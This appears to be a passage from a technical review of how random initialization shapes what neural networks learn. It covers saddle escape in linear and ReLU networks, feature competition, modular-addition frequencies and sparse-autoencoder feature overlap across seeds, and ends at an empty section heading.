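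In a two-layer network near the origin, the part of the weights that carries component i grows like e^(sᵢt). The ratio of the strongest component to the next therefore grows like e^((s₁ − s₂)t). With smaller initial weights, the network takes longer to leave the saddle, so this ratio becomes larger. In the limit of vanishingly small initial weights, the other components are negligible compared with the strongest when the network leaves the saddle.

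Jacot and colleagues proved a precise version for networks of any depth L. Their theorem assumes that the loss gradient at the zero matrix has a unique largest singular value. The wide network's escape path from the origin then approaches a fixed path of a network with one unit in each hidden layer, up to a rotation of the wide network's hidden layers. This happens with probability 1 for networks of two or three layers. For deeper networks, they proved only that the probability is at least one half, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

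A rotation of a hidden layer mixes its units and undoes the mixing in the next layer, so it is a parameter symmetry. With a single hidden unit, the only "rotations" are multiplication by 1 and by −1, so the random choice is one of sign, as in the two-weight network. With two hidden units, the equivalent solutions form a closed loop, which Ladewig and colleagues traced for a network with one input and one output. The initial weights determine the point on the loop, but in the limit they don't affect the function the network computes as it leaves the saddle.

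The escape time depends strongly on depth. If σ is the scale of the initial weights, the escape time grows like ln(1/σ) for two layers and like σ^(−(L−2)) for L > 2 layers. Making the initial weights a hundred times smaller adds a fixed amount of time for a two-layer network, but multiplies the time by about 100 for three layers and about 10,000 for four.

The theorem covers only training from the origin to the next saddle, where the network has learned one component. Jacot and colleagues conjectured that training then continues through saddles of rank two, three and so on, again with nothing random except rotations. They named two obstacles to a proof. The network might approach the next saddle from an unfavorable direction, and in deeper networks the loss surface around that saddle has a different shape from the surface around the origin. Adding a little random noise near each saddle would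 solve the first problem.

The experiments agree with the conjecture. A four-layer network with 100 units per hidden layer, fitting a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three, passed through three plateaus. But this account applies only when the initial weights are small. With the larger initial weights normally used, a wide enough network starts close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle, and the plateaus disappear.

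The scale of the initial weights can also change what the network learns. In another experiment, networks had to fill in a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. Many matrices fit the given entries equally well. From small initial weights, training found a solution of low rank, and the error on the hidden entries approached zero. From large initial weights, it found a solution of almost full rank that did no better on the hidden entries than guessing zero. Within each regime, the error on the hidden entries became more consistent across seven seeds as the networks grew wider. In this experiment, the scale the designer chose affected the result far more than the random draw of the weights.

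### Extensions to nonlinear networks

Practical networks apply a nonlinear function at each hidden unit, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) analysed how a ReLU network leaves the saddle at the origin. Along the fastest escape direction, the weight matrices of the later layers have approximately rank one, and the approximation improves with depth. The first layers can be more complicated. For one simple dataset in the paper, the first weight matrix has rank two. Bantzis et al. conjecture that the network then passes through further saddles, with a suitably modified notion of rank increasing each time.

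The theorem describes the fastest escape direction from the saddle. It doesn't establish that training from random weights always follows that direction, and a ReLU network can have other, slower ones. So the initial weights may have more influence on the function the network learns in a ReLU network than in a linear one.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth nonlinearities. Its length depends on the number r of layers that start with small weights, not on the total depth. If those weights have scale ε, the time grows like ln(1/ε) for r = 2 and like ε^(−(r−2)) for larger r. They require the target to have some linear correlation with the input, since otherwise nothing drives the network off the saddle at this order.

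They also found that a network with a single output starts learning all the features in the target together as it leaves the first saddle, in proportions fixed by the target and the inputs. The linear case suggests why, since a matrix with one row has only one component. A plateau followed by a drop in the loss therefore doesn't show that the network has selected one feature and left the others for later.

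*Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) proved that, in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU-like units, any escape from a saddle must change the weights of particular units, called escape neurons. This excludes some escape routes that earlier work had left open. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives one framework for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks, in which training moves from solutions that need few hidden units to solutions that need more. Nobody has yet extended the proof to all of training in the general case, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists this as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

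### When two components tie

The theorem of Jacot and colleagues excludes ties, but when there is a tie, chance differences in the initial weights can change which function the network learns. For example, suppose a network with two inputs, two outputs and a single hidden unit is trained on the target diag(s, s), which multiplies both inputs by s. One hidden unit can represent only one component of this target, so the network has to omit the other.

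Let the vector a hold the two input weights and b the two output weights. Near the origin, a + b grows like e^(st) and a − b shrinks like e^(−st). Both components of a + b grow at the same rate, so its direction stays the same. When the initial weights are very small, the network ends up computing s·nnᵀ, where n is the unit vector along the initial a + b.

If n points along the first axis, the network passes on the first input and ignores the second. If n points along the diagonal, both outputs equal s times the average of the two inputs. Every such network has a loss of ½s², and with Gaussian initial weights every direction is equally likely. Reversing n changes only the weights, not the function, but turning n by any angle less than half a turn gives a different function. The possible networks therefore form a circle instead of the pitchfork's mirror-image pair, and an exact symmetry of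 the task connects them.

This arbitrary selection depends on the narrow hidden layer. With two hidden units, the network could learn both components, and all runs would then compute the same function. Selection can still occur in a wide network when features are redundant, with several predicting the training data equally well.

Exact ties are also easily broken. In a training set of 1,000 random inputs with equal expected variance in both directions, the sample variance will typically be several per cent larger in one direction than in the other. So we should work out what happens with a slight preference, such as the target diag(1.05, 1.00).

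Suppose for simplicity that a = b = w, where w now has two entries. They obey

dw₁/dt = (1.05 − |w|²)w₁ and dw₂/dt = (1.00 − |w|²)w₂.

The ratio w₁/w₂ therefore grows like e^(0.05t) throughout training. With σ = 0.001 the plateau lasts about 6.9 units of time, so the stronger direction's lead grows by a factor of only about 1.4. With σ = 10⁻⁹ it lasts about 20.7, and the factor is 2.8.

If the stronger direction grows by k times as large a factor as the weaker one during the plateau, the weaker one is still ahead at the end whenever it started more than k times larger. For two independent Gaussian entries, this happens with probability (2/π) arctan(1/k), which is about 39% for σ = 0.001 and 22% for σ = 10⁻⁹. Reducing it to 1% would require initial weights around 10⁻³⁶. The theorem is correct in the limit of vanishing weights, but for a near tie no practical initialization comes close to that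 limit. With a clear difference, such as diag(2, 1), the weaker direction leads in under 2% of runs at σ = 0.001.

The weaker component doesn't stay ahead, however. Saxe and colleagues showed that with a narrow hidden layer, every resting state is unstable except the one in which the network has learned the strongest components. In this example, a network that has learned only the weaker component has a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the best solution, and any trace of the stronger component grows at a rate of 0.05.

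Suppose that w₁ starts at 0.001 and w₂ at 0.003. The network leaves the first plateau after about 6 units of time, when w₂, the weaker direction, leads by a factor of about 2.2. The two are equal at t = 22, and w₁ leads tenfold only at t = 68. The loss falls from 1.05 to about 0.54 in the first escape, then only to about 0.50 over the next 60 or so units of time. Someone watching the loss curve could easily stop training during this second, much slower decline and keep a network that mostly passes on the wrong input.

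Here, the accidental choice delays training from reaching the lower-loss solution but does not prevent it. Even a small difference in loss decides the final outcome if a downhill path connects the two solutions and training continues long enough. On the tilted two-valley surface, by contrast, a barrier separates the valleys, so a ball in the higher one can stay there indefinitely. Whether accidental choices last in a larger network depends partly on whether such a barrier separates the solutions.

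### When training erases the initial asymmetry

A saddle amplifies small initial differences, but not every loss surface has one where training begins. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models*, study a case where these differences shrink instead. A diffusion model learns to generate data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise. The linear version uses a single weight matrix W to do this.

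If the data vary equally in all directions, the correct W treats all directions equally too. A random initial W does not. Vastola and Rajan measure the asymmetry by how much W changes, on average, when one rotates the coordinates. With unlimited data, the part that comes from the initial weights is

ξ²(1 − 1/D²)e^(−2(v + κ)τ),

where ξ sets the size of the initial weights, D is the number of dimensions, v is the variance of the data, κ is the strength of weight decay and τ is training time. With v = 1 and no weight decay, less than one part in 20,000 is left at τ = 5.

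The weights of this model enter through one matrix rather than a product, so the loss is a bowl with a single minimum, and training reaches it from any starting point. The task has the same sort of symmetry as the diag(s, s) example, but here the symmetric solution is an attractor instead of a saddle. Symmetry in the task alone therefore doesn't imply that a network must make an arbitrary choice.

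An exception occurs when the model has fewer training examples than dimensions. The data then don't vary in some directions, so the loss is flat along the corresponding weights, and without weight decay those weights keep their initial values. With 100 examples in 200 dimensions, half of the initial asymmetry remains however long training lasts. This asymmetry doesn't affect outputs on the training examples, but the model's response to an input with a component in one of the missing directions depends on its random initialization. Any positive amount of weight decay eventually removes this dependence.

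Noise in the training targets breaks the symmetry more durably. A diffusion model's targets are correct only on average, and the resulting asymmetry remains even when there are more examples than dimensions. But this asymmetry comes from the data, so two runs with the same sufficiently large dataset and different initial weights would end with the same asymmetry. Changing the initial weights would therefore not reveal it.

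Training noise may also erase traces of a deep network's initial weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that random batches and finite step sizes can remove structure that gradient flow would have preserved. If so, an experiment that follows gradient flow closely could exaggerate how much the initial weights matter in ordinary training.

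## Arbitrary choices that leave behaviour unchanged

Random starting weights can permanently affect a trained network's weights without changing what the network does, as they do with the signs in the two-weight network. Wider networks have many more choices of this kind because swapping any two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged.

### Which unit takes which role

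A network with one hidden layer of m units computes

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + … + vₘσ(wₘ·x),

where wⱼ holds the input weights of unit j, vⱼ is its output weight and σ is the nonlinearity. Exchanging two units only reorders the terms in the sum, so it is a parameter symmetry, known as permutation symmetry. A layer of 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings, and they all compute the same function.

If two units start with exactly the same weights, training can't separate them. For a squared-error loss, the slopes for unit j are

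∂L/∂vⱼ = ⟨e σ(wⱼ·x)⟩ and ∂L/∂wⱼ = ⟨e vⱼ σ′(wⱼ·x) x⟩,

where e is the network's error on an example and the angle brackets average over the examples in a training step. The error is the same for every unit, so two units with equal weights receive equal updates and remain equal. Random data order doesn't help, because both units receive the same examples. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, give the general result: a network that starts in an exactly symmetric state trains just as a smaller network would. Only something that affects the units differently, such as different initial weights or independent noise in each weight, can separate them.

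Suppose a network with two ReLU units has to learn f(x) = |x|. Its weights start small, and its output weights start positive. A unit with a positive input weight responds only to positive x, so it can learn only the right arm of the V, while a unit with a negative input weight can learn only the left arm. If the two input weights start with opposite signs, the network learns the whole function, and it doesn't matter which unit learns which arm. If both start positive, the network never learns the left arm.

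With random signs, half of all two-unit networks fail this way, but with ten units the chance that all the signs agree is 1 in 512. Extra units therefore make it likely that at least one unit fills each role, although chance still determines which one.

### When nearly identical units separate

Units with small random weights start out nearly identical and separate as the network learns. Ziyin and colleagues trained a network from small weights to imitate another network, and measured the distance between the weights of pairs of units. The loss fell rapidly at about the times these distances grew past a threshold, and it stayed level in between. Weight decay can also bring units back together during training, since it favours states in which units are identical.

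If two units have equal output weights, swapping them reverses the difference w₁ − w₂ and leaves the sum unchanged. A pitchfork normally needs this reflection symmetry, so this looks like a setting for one. But *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (Alexander, 2026) shows that unit swaps also complicate the textbook account of pitchforks. Alexander replaces each unit's nonlinearity with (1 − λ)z + λσ(z), which changes from linear to fully nonlinear as λ goes from 0 to 1, and looks for a value of λ at which a resting state becomes unstable.

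With one input, two units and output weights of 1, the linear network computes (w₁ + w₂)x. Moving weight from one unit to the other doesn't change the output, so the loss is already flat in that direction at λ = 0. A textbook pitchfork requires the curvature to start positive and then pass through zero. Adding more units creates a second complication, because m identical units have m − 1 independent differences, which can all become unstable together.

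A penalty on large weights makes the flat directions curve upwards, and distinct output weights let one direction become unstable before the others. In Alexander's example with ten tanh units, this happened at λ ≈ 0.72. Distinct output weights also remove the exact swap symmetry, so the equation can contain a quadratic term. For tanh this term is small, so the bifurcation is close to a pitchfork. Alexander varies λ to study the loss surface, but ordinary training keeps the nonlinearity fixed.

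### Addition on a clock

Modular addition is addition on a clock. On a 23-hour clock, 20 + 7 = 4. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 ReLU units on all 529 pairs of numbers from 0 to 22. The network receives each number as a one-hot code, a list of 23 entries with a 1 in that number's place and zeros elsewhere. Every unit therefore has a separate input weight for each number.

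After training, each unit's input weights form a cosine wave that repeats a whole number of times, k, around the clock. Its output weights form another wave with the same frequency. Together, the 512 units use all 11 possible frequencies.

If the units at frequency k have evenly spread phases (positions of the wave's peak), their outputs add up to a score for each candidate answer j that is proportional to

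cos²(πk(x − y)/23) · cos(2πk(x + y − j)/23).

The second factor is largest when j is the correct sum, so each frequency favours the right answer. This formula holds for units that square their input, which He and colleagues used in their theory. They also found that the network's accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with squaring after training.

With a single frequency, the next-best answer scores 96% as much as the right one. The network finds the sum by adding the scores from all 11 frequencies, which makes the gap much larger. For 3 + 5, the total is 5.25 for the correct answer 8, 2.375 for 6 and for 10 (twice each input), and −0.5 for every other number.

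### How a frequency wins a unit

A unit's random initial weights contain all 11 frequencies in different amounts. One frequency comes to dominate through a process that He et al. describe as a lottery. While all the weights are small, the frequencies grow without affecting one another. A frequency grows faster if it starts with a larger amplitude, or if the phase of its output wave is closer to twice the phase of its input wave. He et al. proved that if the starting amplitudes are equal, the frequency with the best-matched phases dominates with high probability.

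Once the phases match and the two layers are in balance, the output amplitude b of a frequency obeys approximately

db/dt = 2pb²,

where p is the number of hours on the clock. Because growth depends on the square of b, even a small lead soon becomes decisive. If one frequency starts 10% ahead, then by the time it has grown a hundredfold its rival has grown only tenfold, so it is now 11 times larger. In the linear network with two tied components, both grew at the same exponential rate, and the unit kept whatever mixture it started with. Here a tie between frequencies usually ends with one winner in each unit.

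The tie comes from an exact symmetry of the task. Multiplying every number by 5 on the 23-hour clock keeps correct sums correct but changes a wave of frequency k into one of frequency 5k. Because 23 is prime, multiplying by a suitable number can turn any of the 11 frequencies into any other. If the initial weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, a given unit is therefore equally likely to end up with any of the frequencies.

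If each of 512 units independently drew one of the 11 frequencies, the chance that any frequency would be absent is less than 10⁻²⁰. With only 20 units, 1.6 frequencies would be absent on average. In a wide enough network, the seed therefore determines which units carry each frequency but almost never affects whether a frequency is present.

### When the data favour some frequencies

The order of learning can depend on the data instead. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) also studied modular addition, but allowed the input code to be any pattern of numbers, shifted around the clock to represent each hour. The pattern is a sum of waves, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. They showed that a network starting from small weights learns the waves in decreasing order of coefficient.

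In one experiment, the clock had 20 hours and the pattern contained three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. A network with 18 units learned them in that order. According to the paper's formula, the loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56, then 0.31, then 0. The paper's lower bound on the waiting time before each drop scales with the inverse cube of the coefficient, so halving a coefficient makes the bound eight times as long, all else being equal.

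A one-hot code contains every frequency with the same coefficient, so this rule does not predict which frequencies the network that He and colleagues trained would learn first. The two accounts are compatible because unequal coefficients determine which frequencies a network learns first, and when the coefficients are equal, the initial weights determine which frequency each unit learns.

Chance can still matter when the options aren't tied. Kunin and colleagues state that the correlation between a unit's output and the remaining error has a local maximum only at the strongest frequency. That can't be right, because a unit tuned to a weaker frequency will stay there if its weights have a fixed total size. Mixing in a small amount ε of the strongest frequency adds a term of order ε³ to the correlation but subtracts a larger one of order ε².

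In the simplified case where phases match and layers balance, the frequency with the largest product of starting amplitude and cubed coefficient wins the unit. If the coefficients are 10 and 5, the weaker frequency must start more than eight times larger to win, but if they are 1.05 and 1, a 16% lead is enough. Shrinking all the initial weights by the same factor doesn't change the winner, whereas in a linear network it would favour the stronger component. The network as a whole can still learn strong frequencies first, because the units tuned to them grow fastest.

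### Do networks with different frequencies behave differently?

Two networks that give the correct sum for all 529 pairs give the same answers across the whole task, even if they use different frequencies, but their confidence in those answers can differ. A network using only frequency 1 would be least confident about pairs that differ by 11, and its next-best answers would be off by 1. A network using only frequency 5 would be least confident about pairs that differ by 7, and its next-best answers would be off by 9.

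These differences shrink as networks use more of the frequencies. In a comparison by He and colleagues, predictors with 128 units and evenly spread phases had a loss of 1.64 with one frequency and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. If two networks both use all 11 in roughly equal amounts, how they assign frequencies to units has almost no effect on the output. Networks that use different frequencies might still respond differently to an input that represents no single number, such as an average of the codes for 3 and 4, but such inputs lie outside the task.

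Two networks could both be perfectly accurate on the training data and still disagree on other inputs. When He and colleagues trained on only three quarters of the pairs, the network first memorized them. It could then also answer their mirror images correctly (5 + 3 if it had trained on 3 + 5), but it didn't learn the remaining pairs until much later.

### The Feature Lottery

Researchers often study a language model's internals with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Yang (2026) proposes in *Feature Lottery?* that such features emerge through a pitchfork bifurcation.

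Yang derives the pitchfork for a probe attached to a network's output. The probe describes the outputs as K clusters, each with a movable centre and the same precision β, which is the inverse of the cluster's variance. At first all the centres sit together at the average output. The curvature of the probe's loss, for moving the centres apart along a direction in which the outputs have variance s², is

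(β/K)(1 − βs²).

The centres first separate in the direction of greatest variance, once β exceeds 1/s², where s² is the variance in that direction. If that variance is 4, the threshold is 0.25. With two centres, swapping them is a reflection, and their separation follows the normal form of the pitchfork. With K centres, K − 1 ways of separating become unstable at the same value of β.

The probe doesn't influence the network it observes, so the derivation shows that the probe's centres undergo a pitchfork bifurcation, not that the network's weights do. Yang's claim that a sparse autoencoder's features must similarly settle into one of several possible directions needs separate evidence.

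Some evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, whose weights stayed fixed. Yang scored each feature's purity, or how consistently the words that activate it belong to one part of speech. Features ranked in the top tenth after 5% of training ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for those in the bottom tenth. The chance level was 0.22.

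The early ranking had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the final ranking, so it accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in final ranks. It was also taken after training had begun, and was almost uninformative before the bifurcation. Purity measures how clean a feature is, so we can't tell from these results whether another seed would have produced a different set of features.

### The same model, described by different features

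In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained several sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order. Only the initial weights differed.

Reordering a sparse autoencoder's features doesn't change what it computes, so Paulo and Belrose found the best one-to-one matching between the features of each pair of autoencoders. They did this separately for the weights that detect features and the weights that rebuild the activity from those features. Two features counted as shared if both matchings paired them and their weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

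By this measure, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest match in the other autoencoder responded to something unrelated. Even across nine autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

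The overlap was greater for autoencoders that used ReLU with a sparsity penalty than for those that kept only a fixed number of the most active features. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger feature sets reduced it.

These differences remain after the units are matched, so the autoencoders have learned different functions, not the same function with its units reordered. But they all describe the same language model, with the same weights and behaviour. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to break down the model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

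### Testing for different goals

If researchers train two agents with different seeds and find that their internal features don't match, that alone is not evidence that the agents have different goals. Researchers should expect a mismatch whether or not the goals are the same, since even two descriptions of a single model can disagree on most features.

The researchers still need to compare the agents' behaviour in off-distribution situations where the candidate goals require different actions. They could check every possible input on a 23-hour clock, but no one can do that for an agent in an open-ended environment, so the result depends heavily on which situations they choose.

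Internal features can help with that choice, just as a network's frequencies help predict which sums will be hardest for it. If the agents behave differently, researchers can test whether a particular feature is responsible by changing only that feature in one agent and checking whether that agent then chooses as the other did.

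## Competition between features that predict the training data equally well

Suppose every triangle in a set of training images is red and every square is blue. A network can label these images correctly by colour, by shape or by a mixture of the two, and only its response to an image such as a blue triangle shows which it learned. In a model with only two features, one can calculate when the initial weights determine the outcome.

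### Two features that always agree

The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two input features. In training, both features always have the same value x, and the correct output is also x. If x has a mean square of 1, the loss is ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)². Minimizing the loss therefore requires w₁ + w₂ = 1 but does not determine the individual weights. For a test input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the trained model outputs 1 if it uses only feature 1 and −1 if it uses only feature 2.

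To include depth, let each w equal u^L, as if each feature had its own chain of L layers with the same weight u in every layer. If both u's start small and positive, gradient flow gives

du₁/dt = L u₁^(L−1) e and du₂/dt = L u₂^(L−1) e,

where e = 1 − w₁ − w₂ is the remaining error. Both equations contain the same e, so one comparison between the weights stays constant throughout training.

With L = 1, both weights grow at the rate e, so the difference u₁ − u₂ stays constant. With L = 2, each weight u grows at the rate 2ue, so the ratio u₁/u₂ stays constant. With L = 3, each grows at the rate 3u²e, so 1/u falls at the rate 3e for both features and 1/u₂ − 1/u₁ stays constant.

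Suppose feature 1 has a 20% head start, with u₁ = 0.012 and u₂ = 0.010. With one layer, the difference stays at 0.002, so the final weights are 0.501 and 0.499. With two layers, the ratio of the u's stays at 1.2, so the ratio of the w's is 1.2² = 1.44 and the final weights are 0.59 and 0.41. With three layers, 1/u₂ − 1/u₁ stays at 100 − 83.3 = 16.7. When u₁ is close to 1, 1/u₂ is therefore about 17.7, and w₂ is only about 0.0002.

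The three-layer result is so lopsided because each u grows at a rate proportional to its own square, as do the frequencies competing for a unit in modular addition. While the error is still close to 1, u equals u(0)/(1 − 3u(0)t), which becomes large near t = 1/(3u(0)). This time is 27.8 for feature 1 and 33.3 for feature 2, so feature 1 fits the data first. The error then vanishes, and feature 2 stops growing.

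Exchanging the two features is an exact symmetry of the task, so with unbiased initial weights each feature wins half the time.

The size of the initial weights matters too. The table gives feature 1's final share for the same 20% head start at three sizes.

| Depth | Conserved quantity | Start 0.012, 0.010 | Start 0.12, 0.10 | Start 0.36, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ − u₂ | 0.501 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
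| 2 | u₁/u₂ | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1/u₂ − 1/u₁ | 0.9998 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

In a three-layer network, smaller initial weights make the outcome more one-sided. With the smallest initial weights, even a 1% head start gives feature 1 a share of 88%.

Width can have the opposite effect. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) summarizes an exact result that making a network of this kind k times wider has the same effect as multiplying the initial scale by √k. A large width or initial scale favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared w's, which here is the even split. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) adds that starting weights of very unequal size in different layers also favour this solution, even when the overall scale is small.

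### What weight decay favours

Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)(u₁² + u₂²). Among solutions with w₁ + w₂ = 1, a weak penalty favours those that minimise w₁^(2/L) + w₂^(2/L). With one layer, this sum is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a single feature, so weight decay favours the even split. With two layers, it is 1 for every split. With three layers, it is 1.26 for an even split and 1 for a single feature, so the penalty has two equal minima, one at each single-feature solution, and a maximum at the even split.

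These minima don't branch off from the middle as they would in a pitchfork. If L varied continuously, the line of solutions would be flat at L = 2, and for any larger L the minima would be at the line's two ends.

Weight decay also changes some of the conserved quantities. In the one-layer model, u₁ − u₂ shrinks like e^(−λt), so the effect of the initial difference gradually disappears. The ratio in the two-layer model still doesn't change. In the three-layer model, 1/u₂ − 1/u₁ grows like e^(λt), so even a solution that mixes both features eventually ends up using only one. The penalty must be weak, however, because with the starting weights above, both features would shrink to zero if λ were larger than 0.036.

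### When one feature is stronger

Real features are rarely equally strong. Suppose feature 2 is 10% stronger, so x₂ = 1.1x in training while x₁ = x. Either feature can still fit the data perfectly, but u₂ now receives a gradient 1.1 times as large.

In the two-layer model, if u₁ grows by a factor of G, u₂ grows by a factor of G^1.1. If u₁ starts at 0.012 and u₂ at 0.010, feature 2 ends up providing 63% of the output despite starting behind. If both initial weights are 10,000 times smaller, its share is 90%, and it slowly approaches 100% as they shrink further. As in the nearly tied linear network, the feature favored by the training objective dominates if the initial weights are small enough, even if it starts behind.

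In the three-layer model, a feature of strength s becomes large near t = 1/(3s·u(0)), so the feature with the larger product of strength and initial weight dominates. That product is 0.012 for feature 1 and 0.011 for feature 2, and feature 1 provides 99.9% of the output. Shrinking both initial weights by the same factor doesn't change which feature dominates.

In *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result for networks in which each input has its own chain of weights. With three or more layers and vanishingly small initial weights, the time a feature needs to grow is a "distance" divided by a "speed". The distance depends on the feature's initial weights, and the speed on its correlation with the remaining error. In an ordinary two-layer network, the distance is the same for every feature, so differences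 in growth time depend only on speed.

The trained network then fits the data with the smallest possible total penalty, where the penalty for each w is its size times its distance. In the three-layer example, the distances are 1/0.012 = 83.3 for feature 1 and 1/0.010 = 100 for feature 2. The total penalty is 83.3 if the network fits the data with feature 1 alone and 100/1.1 = 90.9 with feature 2 alone, so feature 1 wins. The theorem requires a unique winner at every step, so it doesn't cover the exact tie in the two-layer model.

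Chance decides between two features when two conditions hold. Both features must be able to fit the data equally well, so that nothing pushes later training to reverse the choice, and the random difference in their initial weights must outweigh the difference in their strengths. In a network with L ≥ 3 layers and small initial weights, the outcome depends on which feature has the larger s·u(0)^(L−2), where s is the feature's strength and u(0) is its initial weight. With five layers, a 3.2% larger initial weight cancels a 10% disadvantage in strength. With two layers, the initial weight must be about 54% larger if the smaller one is 0.01, and 3.6 times as large if the smaller one is 10⁻⁶.

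When the initial weights of a three-layer network are the absolute values of independent Gaussian draws, the weaker of two competing features wins in 47% of runs if the other is 10% stronger, 30% if it is twice as strong, and 6% if it is ten times as strong.

### Gradient starvation

In the two-feature model, the losing feature stops growing because the other feature has removed the error. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related case, in which one feature occurs in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The more frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

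*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses the effect for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With two classes, this loss multiplies each example's gradient by the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. That probability is typically about 50% at the start, but only 1.8% once the score for the correct class leads by 4. If one feature produces that lead, the network gets very little gradient for learning the others.

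Let z₂* be the trained network's response to feature 2, and s₁ the strength of feature 1. The paper formally defines feature 1 as starving feature 2 if dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, meaning that strengthening feature 1 weakens the trained network's response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features when the first is stronger, assuming the network stays close to a linear function of its weights.

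In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved groups of points. When a straight line could not separate them, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. Shifting the points slightly let a straight line separate the groups by a narrow margin, and the network then relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary, but penalizing the size of the network's outputs instead of its weights did.

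Starvation explains how a leading feature keeps another from being learned, but it doesn't make it random which feature leads. In the linearized theory with weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so the random initial weights can affect the outcome only through the strengths they give the features. In a very wide network, those strengths vary little between seeds.

### Which cues networks learned

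Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of shapes with various textures and colours, and trained two kinds of image network on labels that two of these features predicted perfectly. They tested how accurately a linear classifier could read each feature from the network's internal activity. Colour was easier to read than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was easier to read than texture when both did. The order was the same in untrained networks, so training favoured the feature that was already easiest to read from a network with random weights.

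A further experiment measured whether the network used an easy feature, which needed only a linear calculation, or a hard one, which depended on whether two bits differed. The network relied more on the easy feature, although it agreed with the label 80% of the time and the hard one agreed 90% of the time.

These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of random seeds, because Hermann and Lampinen kept the initial weights fixed across their image experiments. Also, a network doesn't necessarily use the features that a classifier can decode from it.

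In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested how networks behave across different random seeds. They trained networks on simple images in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each perfectly predicted which of three labels was correct. They then showed the networks images in which the cues disagreed and measured how often the answer matched each cue. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue.

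Scimeca and colleagues trained three types of network from ten random initializations each. The average score for colour was close to 100% for every type, too high for even one run in ten to have relied on another cue. On photographs of faces, no single cue explained all the answers, but the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. This ranking stayed the same across runs, and when they removed the leading cue, the next one took its place.

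Solutions based on the other cues exist. Scimeca and colleagues produced them by training networks on images where only one cue predicted the label, then changed the weights randomly and retrained on the ambiguous data. The networks kept using their original cue after a small change, but those trained on shape, scale or orientation moved towards colour after a larger one. By this measure, colour had the largest basin of attraction.

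They also found paths of nearly zero training loss between solutions based on different cues. Along these paths, the network usually switched abruptly from one cue to the other. The line w₁ + w₂ = 1 is a simple example. No barrier in the training loss separates its two ends, but without weight decay, no gradient moves the network along it.

### Why the simple cue usually wins

Researchers call this preference "simplicity bias", the tendency of networks to learn simple functions when more complex ones would fit the data as well. To measure simplicity, Scimeca and colleagues found the smallest network that could learn each cue alone. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. They argue that simple functions occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find them. The bound they cite limits how common a complex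 function can be but doesn't guarantee that every simple function is common.

Another explanation is that training extracts some features more quickly than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. Enlarging an object in an image made its colour more available.

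The bias grew with the network's depth, as in the two-feature model. But Hermann and colleagues reported means over ten runs, so a mean near zero could come from ten networks that each use both features, or from five that use one feature and five that use the other.

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) identified another source of advantage. Their network had to translate inputs from several sources into outputs for several destinations. It could learn a separate pathway for each route from source to destination or share one pathway among all routes. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but only the shared pathway worked on routes absent from training.

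A shared pathway learns faster because it receives gradients from every route that uses it. With ten sources and ten destinations, sharing across all routes makes the hidden layer's growth rate 100 times larger and the outer layers' 10 times larger, according to the equations. The network began to learn the shared pathway reliably when training covered about 40% of the routes, but only if its initial weights were small. With large initial weights, it fit the training routes without learning a shared pathway.

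### Newer work on data, optimizers and architectures

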